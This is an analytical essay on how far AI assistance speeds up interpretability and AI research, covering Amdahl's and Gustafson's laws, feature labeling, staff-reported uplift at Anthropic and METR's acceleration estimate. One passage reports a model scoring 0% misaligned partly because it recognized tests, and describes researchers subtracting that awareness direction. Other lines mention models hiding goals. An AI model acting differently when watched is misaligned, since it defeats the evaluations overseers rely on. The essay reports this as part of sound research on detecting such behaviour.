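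So far, most of the evidence of rapid improvement comes from choosing experiments when a score is available. The tests of choosing questions and interpreting measurements are too new or too small to show a clear trend. Repeating SAEScientist-Bench with newer models, and letting them try steering during the search, would show whether seeing the effects helps them choose better features or whether they misread those results too.

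## Can researchers escape the limit by changing what they do?

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a team that repeats the same study with one faster step, but few teams would do that. Once labeling takes almost no time, a team can label far more features, redesign its studies to rely more on labels, or hand the slow steps to AI as well. Each change can raise the speedup above the 1.33 limit of the 100-hour example, but only under conditions that interpretability research often doesn't meet.

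### Labeling more features

Computer engineers raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law in the 1980s. Sandia National Laboratories, a US research center, ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. In these programs, 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial, meaning that the processors could not share it. Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200 in that case, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

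The difference arose because the engineers did not use the machine to finish an old problem sooner. They made their simulations more detailed until these filled the time available, while serial work such as loading the program hardly grew. Gustafson therefore kept the running time fixed and asked how long a single processor would need for the larger problem. If r is the share of the running time on the parallel machine that goes to serial work, one processor would need r + (1 − r)N times as long. This rearranges to the formula now known as Gustafson's law, which he credited to E. Barsis at Sandia:

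scaled speedup = N + (1 − N)r

Suppose the team in the 100-hour study still spends 25 hours on labeling and 75 on everything else. With a tool that labels 100 times faster, the team can label 50,000 features instead of 500. If the tool counts as 100 processors and the other 75 hours as serial work, the scaled speedup is 100 − 99 × 0.75, or 25.75. The larger study would take 2,575 hours by hand, which is 25.75 times as long. This is consistent with Amdahl's formula, which is for calculating how much sooner the original study would finish.

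Sparse autoencoders are a similar case. The largest one that Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model has about 34 million features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that people can't in practice interpret so many by hand. At three minutes each, the work would take 1.7 million hours, or about 850 people working for a year. Nobody would have spent those hours, so automatic labeling made a new kind of study possible rather than saving time on an existing one.

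Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calls autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody was looking for. For example, researchers have used them to extract a hidden goal and to find that models represent which people or places they know facts about. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead.

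Most of the extra labels will never contribute to a discovery, so they shouldn't count as much as the original 500. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses the same problem with code. He borrows the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. His examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If a label takes a hundredth of the time it used to, it can be worth making even if it is only a hundredth as useful. The 49,500 extra labels could then be worth as little as 495 of the original ones. The team would have 100 times as many labels, but their total value would only have about doubled.

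Checking the labels also limits the speedup. Gustafson's law relies on the serial work staying about the same as the problem grows, but checking time grows with the number of labels. At 50 seconds each, roughly what experts needed in the study by Kim and colleagues, checking 50,000 labels takes 694 hours. The larger study then takes 794 hours instead of 100, and the scaled speedup falls from 25.75 to 3.2. Adding more features would hardly help, because each label now takes about 52 seconds to produce and check instead of three minutes, so the speedup can't exceed 3.5.

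Researchers keep the larger gain when their question is about the dictionary of features as a whole, because they then need to check only a random sample of a few hundred labels.

### Relying more on labels

A team can also design studies that use more of the automated step and less of the others. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Kwa compares kinds of work that can't replace each other to left and right shoes, and kinds that easily can to butter and margarine.

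He applies a standard economic formula to coding and the rest of AI research, and it works equally well for labeling and the rest of an interpretability study:

U = [f s^(e−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(e−1))

U is the overall speedup. As in Amdahl's law, f is the share of time spent on the step before it is automated, and s is the speedup of that step. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time as productively as possible before and after they get the tool, and that no other step becomes faster.

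With e = 0, the bracket becomes f/s + (1 − f) and the power outside it is −1, which gives Amdahl's law. At e = 1 the power would be 1/0, so we have to take the limit as e approaches 1. When e is close to 1, s^(e−1) is approximately 1 + (e − 1) ln s, where ln is the natural logarithm. The bracket is then about 1 + (e − 1)f ln s, so ln U approaches f ln s and U approaches s^f.

The table applies this to labeling that took 25% of the time and has become 100 times faster.

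| e | Overall speedup | Speedup if labeling took no time | Share of time now spent labeling | Labels produced in the same total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.3% | 1.3 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.78 | 3% | 13 times as many |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit | 25% | 100 times as many |
| 2 | 25.75 | No limit | 97% | 388 times as many |

The speedup therefore depends far more on e than on further improvements to the labeling tool. When e is below 1, the speedup still has a ceiling of (1 − f)^(−1/(1−e)), which generalizes Amdahl's limit of 1/(1 − f). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a ceiling of the same form for AI research as a whole. At e = 2, the formula reduces to fs + (1 − f), so the speedup matches the one in the Gustafson example, but here researchers reach it only by spending nearly all their time on labels.

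#### Can many rough labels replace one careful test?

The value of e between labeling and verifying is probably low. A typical label describes the texts that activate a feature but, as Ronge and colleagues note, does not directly describe the feature's influence on the model's behavior. When they repeated Anthropic's main experiments on the open model Llama 3.1, they could steer the model with its features. However, the results depended heavily on the layer, how strongly they turned the feature up, and the context, which more labels of the same kind would not have revealed.

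Even a perfect match between features and concepts leaves the question open. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known. In one setting, every match between a learned feature and a true one was correct, but this still did not show that changing the learned feature would change the output as its label implies. Testing that takes an experiment:

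1. Give the model an input in which only one true feature is active.
2. Switch off the matching learned feature.
3. Compare the drop in the intended output with the changes in all the others.

Such tests need care. In a related experiment that turned features up, the first version of the code recorded an effect of exactly zero for one feature because it pushed that feature in the wrong direction.

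Tan and colleagues likewise concluded from SAEScientist-Bench that steering separates features that influence the output from those that merely accompany a concept. If software ran steering tests on every feature, verification would become faster too, but the gain would come from automating a second step rather than from replacing verification with labels.

The value of e may be much higher between labeling and choosing a hypothesis. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles deception can either think carefully about where to look or search millions of labels for candidates. Searching may replace much of that thinking, and rough labels are good enough for it. Using a single value of e for the whole study is therefore a simplification.

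Nobody appears to have measured e for interpretability. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who study automation across the whole economy, put the elasticity between tasks substantially below one. They call the slow tasks "weak links" because these tasks limit output even when machines do most of the others. Kwa argues that e between coding and other AI research is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff had almost stopped spending time on code, which he finds implausible. Others at METR disagree with his modeling assumptions. If e for labeling is between 0.5 and 1, the speedup in the example is between 1.66 and 3.16.

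A research group could estimate its own e by recording how it spends its time. If labeling used to take 25% of the hours and now takes 3%, e is about 0.5. If it still takes 25%, e is about 1. This works only if researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa warns that people may spend extra time on AI-assisted work because they enjoy it, which would make e look higher than it is.

### Taking people out of the slow steps

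A team could give the slow steps to AI too, instead of working around them. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewed researcher predicted that human time, now a key constraint, "will drop out" once models pass a certain threshold. Agents still make too many mistakes in judging and interpreting results for this to work reliably in interpretability. If they improve, would people have nothing left to do?

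That depends on what the research is for. If the aim is for people to understand a model, a study isn't finished until they have spent time reading and thinking. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, describes models his team trains to be unusually easy to interpret. Their circuits have only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (small parts of attention heads), and a person can often understand one fully with a day's work. If a day means eight hours, the 100-hour study could become at most 12.5 times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly.

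Methods that produce simpler explanations can shorten the day of human work, which faster labeling can't do. Gao's circuits, for example, are far simpler than the 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task, although they explain behavior of roughly similar complexity.

Gao wants this kind of understanding for two reasons. First, it can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behavior, for example when a model may be hiding its goals. He compares it to using a debugger to see what a program is doing internally, instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Second, he expects it to remain useful as models change. Someone who knows why a software fix works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail than someone who switched settings until the software worked.

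#### Is a working tool enough?

Google DeepMind's team argues instead that incomplete understanding is enough if it helps with an important problem and researchers can measure that it does. Its main example is an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented this awareness and subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%, so they had partly repaired the test without explaining the whole model.

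A commenter on Gao's post doubts that people can ever fully understand a model, because models absorb much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it. Even answering one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, doesn't make human understanding its goal. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC's researchers don't mean human understanding when they speak of understanding a network's structure, because they expect most such structures to be too complex for people to understand. In *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of very small models for researchers to explain, an explanation is a way of using a model's internal structure to estimate how large its errors are. ARC scores the estimate numerically, so nobody has to read the explanation to find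 out how accurate it is.

As a compromise, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its internal activity. One part of the assistant compresses the activity into a short list of concepts, and a second part answers people's questions using only that list. Most of the understanding stays in the assistant, but people can inspect the list and test the answers. Developers could also reward the assistant for how well people perform with its help, though the proposal allows another language model to take their place.

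A working tool is enough when people can easily confirm that it works. A team that wants to stop a model from inventing citations, for example, can count invented citations before and after a fix. Confirming that a model has no hidden goals is much harder, because no set of tests covers every situation. Google DeepMind's team itself warns about measures that are easy to satisfy, such as a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions like "I should lie now". Somebody has to judge whether the test still represents the real problem, so even the pragmatic approach needs some human thinking.

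#### The novelty bottleneck

Perhaps the human share of the work could still shrink towards zero as agents improve. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model in which it doesn't do so gradually. It treats a task as E separate decisions, and adds up the human effort H as follows:

H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

Here ν is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The other terms are the average effort per decision spent checking the agent's work, correcting it, and dividing the task into parts. A better agent reduces the total in the brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. The effort stops growing with the task only when every term in the brackets reaches zero.

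In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel and people spend 0.84 units of effort per decision. With a much more capable agent that corrects most of its own mistakes, they spend 0.36 units, 0.30 of which go to telling the agent what they want. In interpretability, that would include deciding which behavior to explain and what counts as an adequate explanation.

The simulations use invented numbers, so they can't show that real work follows this pattern. Liang says that the straight-line growth follows from his assumptions, and describes how it could fail. Software might check results without anyone inspecting them, one instruction might settle many later decisions, or an agent might learn what the person wants during the task. He thinks the last is the most likely to overturn his model, although he knew of no system that could do it when he wrote in March 2026.

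Automatic checking seems more immediately possible for interpretability, since computers can already run many causal tests. But Liang also holds that "uncomprehended output is noise, not work". Anyone who accepts ARC's view of explanation would reject that claim, so the disagreement about human understanding affects the model too.

### How much research can run in parallel?

If AI did every step and nobody needed to understand the results, a lab could run thousands of agents at once. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this would not multiply progress by the number of agents. He points out that a second factory can double the output of goods, but a second team adds no new discovery if it finds the same thing as the first.

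He describes two obstacles. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra computers can't shorten the whole sequence. Agents also have to divide up the work, learn from each other and combine what they find. If the methods for doing this improve as fast as the number of agents grows, coordination imposes no new limit. If the methods improve more slowly, progress may accelerate less or settle at a faster but steady rate. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share records instantly, but copies of one model also tend to share biases.

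Trammell proposes giving a well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring how much more they achieve. Some existing experiments come close, though none is about interpretability. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents working on programming tasks while keeping the total amount of text they processed the same. Going from one agent to 15 cut the elapsed time by a factor of 6.6 on one task and 7.3 on average across four others. These speedups are roughly what Amdahl's formula gives if 8% to 9% of the work cannot be shared. Even an unlimited number of agents would then finish the work only about 11 to 13 times faster.

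The workers also needed direction. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a separate agent reads the results and assigns experiments. Without its assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature. In an older system, two agents duplicated each other's work twice, the second time even after one had posted a note claiming the task.

Parallel agents don't always produce better results for the same money, either. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four independent agents that shared the same budget. The four did 10% to 21% better on three tasks, but no better at improving the training of a small language model. On one of the three tasks, their average score rose by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget. Agents that shared their solutions and periodically discarded all but the best beat the independent agents by an average of 10%.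 This supports Trammell's point that the limit depends on how agents are organized, and that better methods can raise it.

Running experiments in parallel can make results worse. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, one agent launched three training runs at once, got no output when it checked on them, and ended with a score of zero. Agents in this experiment generally spent their time fixing coordination problems instead of exploring more ideas.

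Liang's model suggests that adding people has limits too. In his illustration, a project without AI finishes soonest with 100 people and takes 100 units of time. If agents make each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. That is less than twice as fast, because each person has to fit their work with much more output from everyone else.

Features can be labeled almost entirely in parallel, because one feature's label rarely depends on another's. Finding a circuit is more sequential. In the study of Mary and John, a thousand agents could have searched the original model at once, but they could not have looked for the heads that take over the copying until they knew which heads to switch off.

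## What do claims of large research multipliers measure?

Automating both the labels and the code makes the 100-hour example study about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff have reported much larger multipliers for their own work, first 4 and later about 12, and eight times as much code per engineer. These figures come from AI development in general, not from interpretability. A research multiplier can measure speed on one task, the amount of code, researcher uplift or the pace of progress, and these figures don't all measure the same one.

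### From one task to the pace of progress

The largest claimed speedups are often for single tasks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, when such work usually takes two to three days. That is roughly a tenfold speedup, but Anthropic chose the example, and it covers only one of the many tasks in an engineer's week. Some claimed savings are also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have spent that long on them without Claude, so the estimate overstates the time saved.

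Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The second figure measures how much faster the program runs, so it doesn't mean that anyone's research sped up by the same factor.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures speed on one task more carefully. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

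The eightfold figure measures lines of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day into the company's software as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which a researcher's total useful output rises with AI help. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4.

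According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passed, without AI. Everything would have to go four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who developed this argument, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

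The pace of progress is how fast research results improve. It depends on researchers, but also on how much computing power they have for experiments and how hard the remaining problems are.

All four can differ within a single interpretability team. In the earlier examples, labeling features 100 times faster gave a team up to 100 times as many labels, but it made the original study only 1.33 times faster. When one expert had to check everything, the team finished no more studies than before.

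### What does eight times the code imply?

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out researcher uplift at Anthropic from the amount of code. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI sped up nothing else, and that a line of code was worth as much as before. If M is the factor by which code output rose and f is the share of time that coding used to take, the simplest version of his estimate is:

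researcher uplift = M^f = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This version sets the elasticity of substitution, e, to 1, so researchers keep spending half their time on code. Nobody knows the true value of e. It made an enormous difference in the labeling example but makes very little here. The table shows what different values would imply if code output rose eightfold.

| e | Coding must be this many times faster | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
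|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift comes out at nearly 3 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, because Kwa starts from how much code people produced rather than how fast their tools were. If code is a poor substitute, as with an e of 0.5, researchers move most of their coding time to other work, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding 23 times faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

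The match is also partly luck. When e is close to 1, raising it by one unit changes the natural logarithm of the uplift by about:

f(1 − f) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, that is, when M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that, so changing e by a whole unit would change the uplift by only about 2%.

The share of time that used to go to coding matters far more. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.7 if that share was 25% and 4.8 if it was 75%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it.

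#### Why the strict form of Amdahl's law doesn't fit

If e is zero, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes. If the other half of the work goes no faster, total output and the amount of code can at most double. An eightfold rise is impossible under Kwa's assumptions. Amdahl's law would allow it only if coding had taken at least 87.5% of the time before AI.

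Either Anthropic's staff are no longer doing the same mix of work, or much of the new code adds little to the research. In the second case, the limit on useful output could still hold even as the amount of code grows.

#### Wordy and barely useful code

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same task. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, and the simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1. When he also allows for AI speeding up important code less than unimportant code, he gets a range of 1.84 to 2.08.

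He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level within two quarters, and he sees no sign that the newer models are much wordier.

Code that works but hardly matters is harder to discount. Suppose that AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that half of what remains is nearly worthless. The amount of useful code has then risen by a factor of 2.7, and the uplift is about 1.6. These discounts are invented, but they aren't extreme. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. If AI also made all other work 1.3 times faster, for example, his simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

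I would put more weight on the general size of this estimate than on its decimals.

### How far can self-reports be trusted?

The same early-2025 METR trial is the best-known example of inaccurate self-reports. METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

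That result is out of date as a measurement of what AI can do. The models were much weaker then, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with the tools. METR has since found that engineers and researchers estimate their own uplift at around 2 on average. METR could not check this estimate with another trial of the same kind, because developers' preference for working with AI had become too strong. Comparing two models, as METR did in its November pilot, avoids asking anyone to work without AI.

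The error in the early trial made a slowdown look like a speedup, overstating speed by a factor of roughly 1.4. Correcting a reported multiplier of 4 for an error of that size would give about 2.8, which is still a large uplift. The error could be larger or smaller for experienced users of much better models.

METR has also criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

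The March poll was better in at least one respect, because it covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. It should therefore leave out work they did only because AI reduced the effort involved. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4.

The figure of about 12 is more recent and refers to help from Anthropic's internal models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says it comes from informal self-reports by staff, so it deserves less weight than the March poll, although the models had improved since then.

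### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

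The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines benchmark results into one number. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this figure is lower either because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR would not be surprised if the real figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

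dprkay (2026), a forum user who replotted the data, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. If that reading is right, part of the 1.9 comes from the jump and will not recur.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If 80% refers to the added pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

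Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. The company's own view seems to have been similar, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

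The estimate is good evidence that AI development at one company has become faster, but weak evidence about any exact figure. It covers only tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely scores on those tasks follow ability in less tidy work. Scores on many of the company's benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

### How much faster must researchers be to double progress?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in three stages that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of 2.

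First, better models come from both more training compute and better software, meaning better algorithms and architectures. If only software progress accelerates, it has to more than double for overall progress to double. For example, suppose that training compute normally supplies half of the progress. It keeps supplying the same amount, so software has to supply three times as much as before:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

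Cotra estimates that software progress would need to be about 2.5 to 3 times faster, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If research labor and experiment compute matter equally, and compute stays on its old path, software progress rises with the square root of labor:

software speedup = √(labor speedup)

Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes a labor speedup of 4 to 9.

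Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra suggests that the labor speedup needed today may be about 10, which she notes is close to the 12 that staff report, but she stresses that her estimate is very uncertain.

Kwa gets a smaller number from a simpler model by Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Without extra compute, doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of 3.5, and an uplift of 2.8 would make progress 1.8 times faster. This also explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress, a month after its staff reported an uplift of 4 in a poll. By the same formula, a true uplift of 4 would have made progress about 2.1 times faster, so the poll probably overstated the uplift.

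#### Did research compute do some of the work?

Both calculations assume that researchers got no more compute for experiments than they would have had anyway. Tadepalli (2026) questions this assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training a model for release is a different use of compute from running experiments.

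Suppose that AI makes researchers K times more productive and the company raises research compute by the same factor. In Greenblatt's model, software progress becomes:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times faster

On this accounting, AI help supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and about 36% to research compute, with the rest due to other factors. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

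This argument rests on incentives, not on records of how much compute Anthropic's researchers received. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, adds that the argument assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. If more compute was expensive or slow to arrive, the company would have added less of it, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. It is also debatable whether compute that a company bought because of AI help should count as a separate cause.

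Tadepalli's point also implies that if labor and research compute rise together, a labor speedup of only 2 to 3 can make software progress 2 to 3 times faster, instead of the 4 to 9 otherwise needed. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 would then be roughly consistent with METR's estimate for the pace of progress, even if the staff reports of 12 are much too high. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find would raise the required speedup again, by an unknown amount.

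The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company meets when progress is twice as fast as before and AI, rather than compute or another input, is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

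### No clear bottleneck, or a bottleneck in human attention?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI development from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Anthropic's own accounts seem to contradict it. The company has called human code review a bottleneck, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) says that human attention now limits what the company gets from its agents. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

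These findings can all be true. Some step always limits output the most, but that limit can change. Anthropic partly automated code review when it became too slow, and its employees now build tools to monitor agents instead of reading everything. METR was asking whether anything would prevent further acceleration, not what currently takes up people's time.

Unread work is also less of a problem in AI development, because a company can test a new training method by training a model and checking its benchmark scores, even if nobody has read every line of the code. The scores can mislead, but they give quick feedback on whether the method helped.

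#### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach research speed multipliers of 5, then 25, then 250 and beyond. The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speedups require almost every part of research to become faster.

In a discussion of the post *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a commenter illustrates the objection by dividing AI research into 200 activities. The commenter supposes that AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and no better at the other 10. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times faster.

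The reply is that AI could still do those 10 activities much faster than people, even if it did them no better. At 30 times human speed, the limit would be:

1 / (0.01 / 30) = 3,000

A commenter who refers to the forecast as "our analysis" defended it in the same thread, saying it already accounts for bottlenecks but acknowledging great uncertainty. The critic later admitted misunderstanding parts of the forecast, but still found the highest speedups hard to believe.

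So they disagree about what would stay slow once AI did all the work. Waiting for experiments is an obvious candidate, since an AI that thinks 30 times faster does not make a training run finish 30 times sooner. People who think the research requires human understanding would add that as another.

METR's finding can't settle this, even though Mowshowitz considers the measured pace several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. A limit of 100x on the overall speedup has almost no effect when the speedup is only 2x. If 1% of the work gains nothing and the other 99% becomes twice as fast, the overall speedup is 1.98x. If the other 99% becomes 1,000 times faster, the overall speedup is 91x. A process can therefore accelerate for a long time before its slowest part noticeably limits it.

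### What carries over to interpretability?

Interpretability has no agreed measure of output, whereas AI development has benchmark scores that most people accept as a rough measure of progress. A team could count labels, papers or circuits, but any of these counts can rise without people understanding models better. METR's figure of 1.9 therefore has no direct equivalent in interpretability, and we can't assume that the field has sped up by the same amount.

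Kwa's method needs only the rise in output and the share of time the work used to take, so it may be easier to transfer. In the 100-hour example, code takes 30% of the time, so under his simplest formula, eight times as much code would give a modest uplift of 1.9. The uplift is likely to be smaller if thinking and planning take up more of a real study, as Nanda's estimate of more than half suggests.

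The method doesn't work for labels. Suppose that labeling took 25% of the time and a team now produces 100 times as many labels. That multiple is far above 7.4, the approximate value at which the elasticity e stops mattering, so the implied uplift depends heavily on e. It is 1.8 if e is 0.5, 3.2 if e is 1, and 7.7 if e is 2. We can therefore infer very little from the number of labels alone about how much more useful research the team is doing.

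The formula can also understate the harm from misleading labels. It gives a misleading label a value of zero, but a false label that someone relies on can make a whole study wrong. If 32% of labels are misleading, as in the sample that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked, a team might count only 68 of every 100, and the uplift at an e of 1 would fall only from 3.2 to 2.9.

Computing power may hold back interpretability research less than it holds back AI development, because much interpretability work uses models far smaller than the leading ones. If compute had an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.45, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 2.5 times faster instead of 1.8 times. The exponent of 0.1 is invented, and research would speed up this much only if human checking did not become the limit instead.

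Most measurements in interpretability research cover a single step. For example, Bai and colleagues timed people checking a study, and Tan and colleagues scored agents on finding one feature. Measuring a multiplier for researchers requires comparing whole studies, including the time people spend on checking and on repeating failed work.

METR's pilot offers a possible study design. Organizers could randomly assign researchers to an older or a newer agent and give them all the same model to explain and the same number of working hours. If the organizers planted a goal in the model, they could count how many explanations were correct. They would also need to count confident wrong answers, because a faster agent could produce more of those as well as more correct ones.
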